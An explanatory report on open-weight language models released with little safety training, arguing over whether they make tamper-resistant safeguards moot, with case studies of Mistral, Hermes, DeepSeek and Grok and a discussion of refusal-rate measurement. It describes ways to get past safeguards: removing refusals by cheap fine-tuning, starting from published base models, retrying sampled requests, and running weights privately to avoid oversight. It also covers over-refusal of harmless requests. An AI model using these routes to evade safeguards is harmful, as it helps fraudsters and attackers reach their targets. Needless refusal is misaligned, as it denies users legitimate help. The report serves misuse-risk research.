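# Open-weight models released with little safety training as substitutes for tampering

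## Open weights, safety training and the argument from substitutes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Many open-weight language models are trained to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training, so researchers have been looking for safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them. But some developers publish models that had little such training in the first place. A person who wants a model without safeguards might download one of those instead, in which case even an unremovable safeguard on another model would provide less protection than it appears to. How much less depends on the hazard, on which models are available, and on what they will answer and how well.

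A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts these numbers during training whenever the network makes a mistake. Anyone with the finished numbers, a suitable computer and some freely available software can run the model without the developer's help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the company's two open-weight models has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the smaller one needs as little as 16 GB. Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training code and data, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source". A developer cannot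 take back a release, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

### From pretraining to refusal

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next one. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text. If a user asks it a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because people also write lists of questions. Nobody has trained it to follow or refuse instructions.

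Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Safety post-training applies the same methods to harmful requests, using examples that show a refusal or redirection and scoring that rewards these responses. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models in this way to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice, and to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round refusals. Trained refusals extend about as far as the developer's examples and what the model generalises from them.

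A minimally safety-trained release is an open-weight model with little or no training to refuse requests. A developer can produce one by doing the instruction tuning and skipping most of the safety training. Published base models also count, though they are more awkward to use.

Refusal training and pretraining data filtering are both model-level safeguards, meaning that the protection is in the weights. Refusal training affects what a model declines, while filtering limits what it knows, which is why OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the gpt-oss training data. Companies that host a model for customers add system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block some requests and answers, account checks, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts.

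None of that comes with a download. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it. The filter is a separate program, and anyone running the model on their own machine can choose not to run it. OpenAI also distinguished the model from the software around it when it called its gpt-oss document a model card "rather than a system card", and it warned businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

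Attackers who run open weights privately can also hide their activity from defenders. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used hosted frontier models risked showing defenders their techniques, goals and targets, and that this risk seems to have deterred many of them. He thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lets attackers avoid that risk because it can carry out long technical tasks on their own hardware. His claim that exposure deterred attackers is an inference and hard to check, but privacy does give an attacker a reason to accept a somewhat weaker model.

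### Altering a model, finding one or training one

Someone who wants a model that does not refuse can get one by tampering with a safety-trained model, which means changing its published weights to remove safeguards. This takes little computing. Casper and colleagues report in a review that further training has consistently undone ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Defences designed to resist tampering last longer, but the best hold for only several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the review, though Casper and colleagues leave open whether collecting suitable training data is a serious obstacle. An attacker can also use a stripped model, a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. Stripped models circulate widely,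 and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put their number in the thousands in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

An attacker can download a model that its developer released with little safety training and use it without altering it. The remaining costs are those of running the model.

Training a model from scratch is far more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Less ambitious models cost much less. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, assumes that even an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing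 budget could not build a model of that level from scratch.

Tamper resistance addresses only the first of these options, alteration. It is meant to make removing a model's safeguards require so much computing, data and skill that an attacker gives up or ends up with a model too damaged to use. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines it more exactly. Let $\theta_G$ be the weights of a model with a safeguard $G$, and let an attack with limited computing turn them into $\theta_G'$. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if a measure of safety stays high on $\theta_G'$ across a broad range of strong attacks. The safeguarded model must also be capable before any attack, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by overwriting the weights with noise.

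That definition depends on the phrase "limited computing". Casper and colleagues note that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough further training on enough data, so a developer can at most make the job onerous. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining budget, because "at that point they could train their own model without safeguards". It makes sense not to test safeguards against attackers who could build their own model instead. But the same reasoning also applies to an attacker with no training budget if a suitable model without safeguards is already available for download.

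### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the argument from substitutes runs as follows.

1. Open-weight models exist that comply with harmful requests as released.
2. They comply on the subjects that matter.
3. They are capable enough for the harm in question.
4. They cost little to run.

Conclusion: making one model hard to tamper with removes little from what an attacker can get.

Developers already reason in a similar way when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models, because on most tests one or more existing open models performed nearly as well, even after OpenAI had deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. This is a judgement of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. It bears on the third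 premise but not the first. Wallace and colleagues had to get past the other models' refusals on one of the biology tests, so at least some of those models were not substitutes as released.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes a similar shortcut. Its main threat model gives attackers access to weaker open-weight models without guardrails and stronger proprietary models with guardrails. It justifies the missing guardrails on the grounds that further training easily removes them. But tamper resistance could hinder attackers who must first tamper with a model or find someone who has.

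While stripped copies of many comparable models circulate, one developer's tamper-resistant model does little to limit attackers, who can use a stripped copy of a different model. This is true even if every developer trains its models carefully. Releases with minimal safety training would become decisive if tamper resistance worked and all the developers of strong safety-trained models adopted it, which is not yet the case. New unsafeguarded models would then come only from developers who never added safeguards. The argument from substitutes is therefore a stronger objection to tamper resistance as a long-term plan for the whole field than the current abundance of stripped copies is, because better engineering could in principle shrink the supply of new stripped copies but could not change other developers' choices.

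The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that an attacker who cannot remove one model's safeguards will know that another model would work instead, and will obtain it.

### One hazard at a time

Whether the premises are true depends on the harm. Phishing and exploit development, both tasks for a cybercriminal, are useful to compare. Phishing text is a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or sending money. Exploit development means writing code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses an exploit development benchmark in which a model receives a vulnerability and has to build the exploit from end to end.

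The first premise needs only one compliant model to be true. A high average refusal rate across open models would not refute it, because an attacker can choose the most compliant model available. The phrase "as released" excludes stripped copies and jailbreaks. "Comply" has to mean giving the help requested, since a model that refuses nothing but answers in generalities is no use to a criminal. Phishing easily meets this condition, at least in principle. A good phishing message looks like ordinary business correspondence, and the request for one need not mention fraud, so even a model with thorough safety training might write it. A request for a working exploit is easier to recognise, but security staff make the same request for legitimate reasons, and a developer who trains its model to refuse them loses useful customers.

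Testing the premise about subjects requires a separate refusal rate for each hazard. A developer who does only a little safety training has to choose which subjects to cover, and could plausibly cover weapons and sexual content but not fraud. A fraudster could then use the model in place of a tampered one, but it would be useless to someone planning a chemical attack. An overall refusal rate would hide this difference. Data filtering is a further complication, because a model with no trained refusals on a subject may still be unable to give useful help with it.

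The two examples differ most clearly in the capability they require. Phishing calls for short, fluent, plausible text. A model that writes this well enough will continue to do so, and nobody can recall its weights, so the third premise stays true for phishing however much frontier models improve, unless mail filters or wary readers raise the standard. An exploit involves many dependent steps, and a mistake in one of them can make the whole attack fail. Defenders can also use the best closed models to find and patch the same flaws, so an attacker with an older model may be too late. The capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, therefore matters a great deal for exploits. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts that lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks for the strongest open model it had tested. The lag relevant to the argument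 is longer unless the strongest open model also complies as released.

To get a compliant model to do a given task, an attacker must give up some combination of money, skill, time and model capability. The smallest such total has to be low relative to what the attacker has and stands to gain. A small model on a home computer can produce phishing messages all day. Exploit development may need a large model, expensive hardware, many long attempts and someone skilled enough to tell a promising failure from a dead end. A well-funded criminal group could easily pay for all of this, but a lone amateur could not.

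All four premises have to be true of the same model. If one open model complies with everything but writes poor code, and another writes excellent code but refuses to attack anything, each premise has an example to support it, but the attacker still has no substitute for a tampered version of the stronger model. For some tasks, an attacker might get around this by using a capable, well-guarded model for the parts that look innocent and a weak, compliant one for the rest, which is why *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* treats the two kinds of model as complementary. How well this works depends on whether the hard part of the task also looks harmful. Phishing has hardly any hard part. In exploit development, the difficult step is often the attack itself, so an attacker who cannot find a strong model that will do it would benefit from tampering and would be hindered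 if tampering stopped working.

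## Which open models were released with little safety training

Open-weight models can substitute for tampering only if they comply with harmful requests as released, and some developers have confirmed that theirs do. Mistral AI, a French company, warned in September 2023 that the chat version of its first model had no moderation mechanism. Nous Research, which builds chat models on other companies' weights, advertises that its models rarely refuse requests. Many cases are less clear because a developer can do some safety training but not much.

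### What counts as a minimally safety-trained release

The term "released with little safety training" applies to one set of published weights, not to a company or a model family. A company's 2023 model can qualify even if its 2026 model does not, and a base model can qualify even if the chat version released the same day does not. The developer here is whoever did the last training before publication. Protections outside the weights do not count. These include system prompts, which are standing instructions that whoever runs the model puts ahead of the user's message.

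There is no clear threshold for "little" safety training, and developers seldom publish how much they did. A workable test is to run the downloaded model without a filter or protective system prompt, send it clearly harmful requests, and see whether it helps. The candidate releases fall into four kinds.

| Kind of release | What the developer did after pretraining | Usual response to a harmful request |
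|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | Continues the text, sometimes with an answer |
| Plain instruction-tuned model | Instruction tuning, with no refusal training added | Answers, with occasional refusals |
| Low-refusal model | Instruction tuning meant to make the model follow the user or system prompt and rarely refuse | Answers, unless the system prompt forbids it |
| Wording-dependent model | Some safety training | Refuses if the request is openly malicious, helps if the same work sounds neutral |

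A model whose safety training was removed can behave just like one released with little of it, and the weights alone may not reveal the difference. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In most safety-trained models, the two sets of activity are about four to eight standard deviations apart. In base models and some models tuned for compliance, they were 0.5 to 1.4 apart. An unaltered Mistral chat model, which complied with 19 of 20 harmful prompts, measured 1.39 and received the scanner's most severe warning. The measurements are noisy, with confidence intervals typically 3.4 standard deviations wide, but even more precise ones would show only that safety training is missing, not whether someone removed it.

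### Mistral's first models and their successors

Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, through a torrent link in late September 2023. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* describes the base version as "a pretrained base model" that "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The company tuned the chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, on public instruction datasets. Its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), called the chat version "a quick demonstration" that the base model was easy to tune and said that it "does not have any moderation mechanism".

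Mistral added that last sentence only after the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger posted examples of the model's answers to harmful questions, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. Röttger mainly objected that a well-funded company should be open about whether it had tested for safety, and should have said from the start if it meant to share an unmoderated model. A week after the release, Mistral's cofounder Arthur Mensch defended the decision, telling a conference audience, "It was not a mistake," according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

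The chat model did refuse some requests. 404 Media found that it would explain how to attack a stranger but declined a question about domestic violence and suggested a therapist. Mistral does not seem to have intended this difference.

*Mistral 7B* (2023), a paper by the company's researchers, showed how a deployer could add refusals afterwards. With a short recommended system prompt, the chat model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the researchers' test set. The system prompt lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality marked out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58. The researchers also had the model classify requests as acceptable or harmful, and 99.4% of those it labelled acceptable were acceptable. So the model could already recognise most harmful requests but did not decline them by default. Someone running the weights privately to get harmful help would leave out the system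 prompt.

Mistral AI followed with the larger Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. By the company's figures, it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. The company tuned the chat version for "careful instruction following". Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) warns that, without a moderating prompt, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given".

Mistral AI next added safeguards outside the weights. In *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), it called "system level guardrails" critical and offered customers the classifier that screens its own chatbot, Le Chat. The company's documentation reports that the classifier's recall on an internal test set ranges from 0.7 to 1.0 by category, so it misses about three in ten harmful texts in the weakest category. Newer Mistral models also refuse more on their own. In *Hannibal Mistral*, a LessWrong post, an 8-billion-parameter model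 from December 2025 refused 77% of plainly harmful prompts, and models from March and May 2026 refused 93–97%. One person ran that test on 30 prompts, so the figures are rough. The newest models probably wouldn't count as minimally safety-trained, but the 2023 models still do, and their licence lets anyone use them without restriction.

### Nous Research's Hermes line

Nous Research removes refusals from its training data, whereas Mistral did not add them. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes models that follow the system prompt and the user's instructions "exactly and neutrally", and contrasts them with commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. One of the filters the team used to improve the quality of its instruction data deleted refusals. The filter was needed because instruction data often includes refusals, which may also explain why Mistral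 7B Instruct, which Mistral tuned on public data, refused some requests and not others.

Hermes 3 came out in August 2024 in three sizes. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and did the instruction tuning themselves. The models depend heavily on the system prompt, and the largest may not behave as an assistant when the prompt is empty. A deployer can therefore instruct a Hermes model to refuse certain requests, and a private user can instruct it not to.

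Nous Research released Hermes 4 in August 2025 and announced it as ["unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned"]. Its model card for the smallest version, *Hermes 4 14B*, includes the phrase "aligned to you". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefusalBench, a test of how often models refuse requests. Its 166 prompts cover 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where a refusal earns the point: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

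On Nous Research's own refusal test, where a higher score means fewer refusals, the largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned at length before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, GPT-5 11.3 and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model 5.6. The 14-billion-weight models allow a closer comparison because Hermes 4 14B and Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B chat model come from the same pretrained base. They scored 74.3 and 42.2 with reasoning switched on, so the gap must come from what each company did after pretraining. These are a developer's scores on its own test, and the judge looked for refusals without checking whether the answers were useful. Even so, the largest version still refused many requests, which is hard to reconcile with the description in VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* of a model "designed to respond to nearly any request".

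In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research again claims the best RefusalBench score of any popular model and again says that the model aligns with the user's values.

### DeepSeek and xAI

DeepSeek, a Chinese company often mentioned in discussions of such models, is harder to classify. It published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, that May. Teknium and colleagues tested the update on RefusalBench, where a higher score means fewer refusals. It scored 16.7, about level with GPT-4o (17.7) and Claude Sonnet 4 (17.0), so it clearly does refuse some requests. DeepSeek's V3, which answers without the long reasoning step, refused less and scored 28.1. The team did not test the original R1, and these results are only weak evidence of how often it refuses.

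R1 might still be wording-dependent. A single score cannot settle this, because the test requires comparing answers to the same task with and without the malicious purpose mentioned. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) suggests a plausible mechanism. It found that safety training built around stock refusal sentences makes models react more to alarming words than to what the user wants. The paper studied the resulting refusals of harmless questions, such as how to blow up a balloon, but a model that reacts this way should also be more likely to help with a harmful request that contains no alarming words. Any developer that trains refusals this way could unintentionally produce a wording-dependent model, and strong safety training may reduce the problem without removing it. This kind is therefore the least certain of the four, and a model belongs in it only if it reliably helps with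 the neutral version of a request.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok-1 in March 2024 as a raw base model that it had not tuned for conversation, so Grok-1 counts as a minimally safety-trained release in the same way as Mistral's base model. In August 2025 it also published the weights of Grok 2, which it had used in its own products. The RefusalBench results include neither. They do include Grok 4, a closed model, which scored 51.3. In the main comparison only the largest Hermes 4, with reasoning switched on, scored higher. This suggests that xAI is content for its products to refuse less than its rivals' do, but it is weak evidence about an older model with different training.

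### Why developers release models this way

Researchers need models without safety training to study what safety training does. Kim and Kim ran their experiments on the base versions of four models because earlier instruction tuning would have confounded the results, and Messenger used two base models for comparison. This is a good reason to give researchers base models, but a weaker reason to release them publicly. A developer could give access only to vetted researchers instead, although that would exclude many people outside large institutions. The need for research models also does not really justify releasing a ready-to-use chat model without safety training. Röttger's criticism applies here too, because a developer can publish an unmoderated model for research and still say plainly what it is and report its test results.

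Developers also want to avoid needless refusals. *Mistral 7B* describes asking Mistral's own model and Meta's Llama 2 how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. With system prompts on for both models, Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds. The paper notes that both models answered correctly with the prompts off. The refusal in this example therefore came from the system prompt, which is where Mistral wanted deployers to put their guardrails.

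Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless questions. To reduce this, Kim and Kim split typical safety answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request, then trained models on one part or both. When trained on both, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set and 41% in another. When trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71% and 60%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A developer can therefore remove many needless refusals without dropping safety training, though the model may comply with more harmful requests.

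Mensch compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software, and put the duty of safe distribution on "the application maker", as Sifted reported. He accepted that companies like his should supply the tools for guardrails. The Hermes 3 report likewise argues that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model, and that putting them in the model cuts off lines of thought in advance. This works when the application maker has customers and a reputation, but not when the application maker is the person who wants the harmful output, because that person will not install a filter against themselves. A model also differs from a programming language because a compiler needs someone who can already write the malware, whereas a capable model may supply the missing skill.

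The developers can fairly reply that trained refusals would not have stopped that person for long either, since Casper and colleagues found that a little further training undoes them. This is the argument from substitutes in reverse. Mistral could cite the ease of tampering as a reason to skip safety training, while critics of tamper resistance cite models like Mistral's as a reason to skip tamper resistance, so each argument holds only while the other weakness remains.

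Expense is another possible reason, but it is less flattering, so developers have less incentive to give it. Mistral assembled its team and built its first model in three months, and safety work would have competed for that time. But training a model to refuse blunt requests is cheap, even for a small company. Kim and Kim mixed 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary ones, and the resulting models complied with only about 0–2% of plainly harmful requests when the safety answers had the standard form. On tests with inputs written to get round refusals, compliance averaged 21% for the Llama model and 16% for the Mistral one. Testing a model properly and making its refusals hold up against such inputs costs more, and a limited budget could prevent a developer from doing so.

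The final argument is that a developer should not choose the user's values. Mistral presented open models as a way to ["fight censorship and bias"] and argued that customers of closed models are stuck with the provider's choices, while an application developer who has the weights can set the guardrails and editorial tone. That is a good reason to publish weights, but not to make compliance the default, because a customer could also loosen a cautious default. Nous goes further and makes compliance the point of the product. Yet it still rewards refusals in three RefusalBench categories, so the company makes some of the choices that it says belong to the user. The people whom a fraudster or stalker targets also have a stake in those choices, but they have no say in a model that is "aligned to you".

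### Hard cases

If someone downloads a base model and gives it ordinary instruction tuning, without intending to make it harmful, the result may still comply with harmful requests. This isn't tampering, because the base model had no refusals to remove. The base and tuned models are separate releases by different developers, and both count as minimally safety-trained. Mistral 7B Instruct is roughly such a case.

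Companies often publish a base model alongside the safety-trained chat version, so developers can avoid the chat version's tamper resistance by starting from the base model. Even a perfectly tamper-resistant Qwen chat model would not have prevented Nous from making Hermes 4 14B, which it built from Alibaba's published base model. The computing is also affordable. Teknium and colleagues report 147 GPU-hours for the smallest Hermes 3 and 2,086 for the largest, or roughly $300 and $4,200 at the $2 an hour used earlier to estimate OpenAI's costs, though preparing the data took the team months. A developer who wants to close this route has to withhold the base model or filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data.

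A model may also refuse requests on the developer's website but comply when downloaded. Mistral screens Le Chat with a classifier, and its protective system prompt from 2023 made otherwise compliant weights refuse every prompt in a test set. Models are classified here by how the downloaded weights behave, so testing only a company's chatbot may well lead to the wrong classification. Some models, such as the largest Hermes 3, may not act as an assistant without a system prompt, so testers should try the weights both with a neutral prompt ("you are a helpful assistant") and with none.

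The last case is a model whose developer trained it mainly to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Chinese developers have a reason to do this, since their public services must satisfy state censors. Safety post-training, as defined here, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a question about a government's history is not harmful. A model that deflects such questions but helps with fraud is therefore minimally safety-trained, however often it refuses overall. A test set that mixes political questions with harmful ones will make this model look safer than it is. R1-0528 does not seem to be a pure example, because it refused about as many RefusalBench requests as GPT-4o did. RefusalBench consists of requests that leading models generally refuse, and most of those models come from American companies with no reason to avoid Chinese politics.

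## How often open model families refuse harmful requests

Whether a release counts as minimally safety-trained depends on how the downloaded model responds to harmful requests. Several organisations now measure this, but their figures are hard to compare because they count different things or run the model differently. One test may find that a model refuses almost all harmful requests and another that it helps with most of them, and both may be accurate.

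### What the rates measure

A refusal test sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines, and the harmful compliance rate is the share that it answers with the help asked for. These rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond without refusing and still not help. It might change the subject, offer generalities or get the answer wrong. Suppose it declines $r$ of $N$ harmful requests, gives real help on $h$ and does something else on $d$. Then

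$$r + h + d = N, \qquad \frac{h}{N} = 1 - \frac{r}{N} - \frac{d}{N}.$$

A tester who counts every non-refusal as harmful compliance is ignoring $d$, which can be large.

Suppose testers put the same 200 harmful requests to three models. Models A and B each refuse 120, a refusal rate of 60%. Model A gives usable help on 64 of the remaining 80, while Model B gives usable help on 16 and vague or mistaken answers to the rest. Their harmful compliance rates, meaning the share of all requests that get usable help, are 32% and 8%. Model C refuses 150 requests, or 75%, and gives usable help on 45, or 22.5%. Model C looks safest by refusal rate, but an attacker would get usable help from it nearly three times as often as from Model B.

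Most refusal tests check whether a model answers, but not whether its answers would work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help a user gets. A developer can also reduce capability without changing refusals. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did this when it removed cyber material from the training data of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a test version trained without these measures, a difference that a refusal test would not measure.

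The usual rates also describe a single attempt. Language models normally pick each next token with some randomness, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a model complies with a given request with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, twenty independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one compliant answer. This is an upper-end estimate because real tries are not independent, and some requests draw a refusal every time. But a person running the weights at home can keep retrying without the risk that a hosting company will notice and close the account.

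The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Testers usually measure it with requests that merely sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Testers sometimes pool harmful and harmless prompts into a single refusal rate, which then depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a pooled refusal rate of 47.5% if half the prompts are harmful, and 73% if four-fifths are.

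### Graders, reasoning text and filters

Testers once identified refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this counts an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. Most now use another language model to label answers. Kim and Kim, whose experiments on refusal training appear above, used a Llama model with 70 billion weights and required it to give a reason for each label. For harmless requests, they told it to separate real compliance from "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overly cautious answers. They compared its labels with people's on 120 examples, half of them refusals. Agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

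Graders agree more on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was harmful. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had a Llama model and a Qwen model grade the same answers. Over-refusal rates were very stable across the two graders, but harmful compliance rates varied substantially. This makes sense because a refusal is usually plain from the first sentence, while judging an answer harmful requires deciding how much detail is too much. Harmful compliance is the less stable measure, but it is the one that bears on whether a model can substitute for a tampered one.

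Two tests with the same name can also differ in how they are run and graded. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests covering subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. The version in HELM, a Stanford collection of model tests, gives the model each request directly and grades the answers with its own classifier. The original wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. A model could therefore do very well on the HELM version and badly on the original. A reader who sees only "HarmBench score" in a company's announcement can't tell which version the company used.

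Reasoning text makes refusals harder to measure. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Hosted services often hide or summarise it, but anyone who runs the weights can read all of it. If a model works out half of an exploit in its reasoning and then declines the request, a grader that reads only the final answer will record a refusal, although the user has half an exploit. A grader that reads everything may mark harmless reasoning as harmful because the model restated the request before rejecting it. A test that stops the model after a fixed number of tokens may also cut it off before it answers, and a tester who counts an empty answer as safe will overstate the model's safety.

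Reasoning can also change whether a model refuses. The largest Hermes 4 model, for example, refused less often on RefusalBench when it reasoned first. A reasoning model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether reasoning was on.

A hosting company's filter can raise a model's measured refusal rate without any change to the weights. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests through a hosting company, the company's filter blocks 70, and the model refuses 6 of the 30 that reach it. The refusal rate is 76% if the blocked requests count as refusals and 20% if they are left out. Ubicloud, a cloud company that has published safety scores for open models, leaves them out and reports them separately, which is better for anyone interested in downloaded weights. The model's refusal rate on all 100 requests would probably be higher than 20%, because the filter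 removed the most obviously harmful ones, which the model would also have been most likely to refuse. The only clean way to measure that rate is to run the weights without the filter.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own hosting, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Comparing them shows how much a published score depends on the set-up, but because the host, reasoning and filter all changed together, the comparison cannot show how much the filter contributed. Neither set-up quite matches an attacker's, since someone running Kimi K3 privately would have no filter and could turn reasoning on or off, whichever produced fewer refusals.

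### The May 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas ran the largest of these comparisons to use only downloaded models. They tested 21 instruction-tuned open-weight models on four public sets of prompts and collected more than 7.1 million answers. They ran the models on their own hardware, so no hosting company's filter affected the answers. They also had each model always choose its most likely next token, which makes the results reproducible but hides the effect of repeated attempts.

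Each answer got one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The harmful compliance rate was the share of toxic prompts that led to unsafe content. This differs slightly from the definition used here, because an answer could be unsafe without being useful to anyone. In one example, a DeepSeek model had to choose between two sets of insulting words to describe mentally ill people and picked one, which was unsafe but would not help a fraudster.

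On OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed mainly to measure over-refusal, results differed widely even among models of about the same size. Meta's Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic prompts and refused 11.12% of harmless ones. Falcon 3 7B gave no unsafe answers and refused 9.47% of harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic prompts and refused 0.26% of harmless ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones.

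Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model that often refuses harmless requests is about as likely as any other to give unsafe answers to toxic prompts. So neither an attacker nor a regulator could use a model's reputation for being preachy or relaxed to guess whether it complies with harmful requests.

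Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama as a conservative family and DeepSeek and Qwen as permissive ones that comply with more harmful requests. Their own OR-Bench results do not fit that description well for Qwen. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.80% of harmless requests, but it also gave unsafe answers to only 0.16% of toxic ones, a lower rate than Llama's.

The DeepSeek model in the audit is a 7-billion-weight distilled model, far smaller than R1 itself. DeepSeek made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. The audited Qwen and DeepSeek models therefore share much of their pretraining, yet the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers nearly 200 times as often. Either DeepSeek started from a Qwen version that rarely refused, or its further training made refusals rarer. Both explanations would fit with Casper and colleagues' finding that ordinary further training undoes refusals. Neither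 requires DeepSeek to have wanted a compliant model, but someone looking for one could download it instead of tampering with another model.

The audit found that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them, based on tests of successive generations on ToxiGen, a set of hate speech prompts. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. From Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5, over-refusal stayed low and harmful compliance fell slightly. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's post-training objectives influence refusals more than model size.

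That is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. They used an analysis of variance to check whether families differ from each other more than models within a family do. The p-values were 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They attribute this to the small number of generations per family. ToxiGen is also a weak test of whether harmful compliance is stable, because nearly every model scores close to zero on it. DeepSeek-R1-7B's worst result for any demographic group on ToxiGen was 0.59%, about a fiftieth of its rate on OR-Bench. Tested only on ToxiGen, DeepSeek-R1-7B would have looked nearly as safe as Llama.

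Al Hasan and Biswas say their data cannot establish whether the pattern will hold for future generations. A family stays steady only as long as its developer keeps the same goals, and the pattern seems to have failed for Mistral. The company's early chat models followed almost any instruction, but its 2026 models refused most of the harmful prompts in the *Hannibal Mistral* test.

### Composite scores and attack tests

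Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that it tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker would do with each. Comparing guarded services with bare weights makes open models look worse, but it is the right comparison for someone deciding which to misuse.

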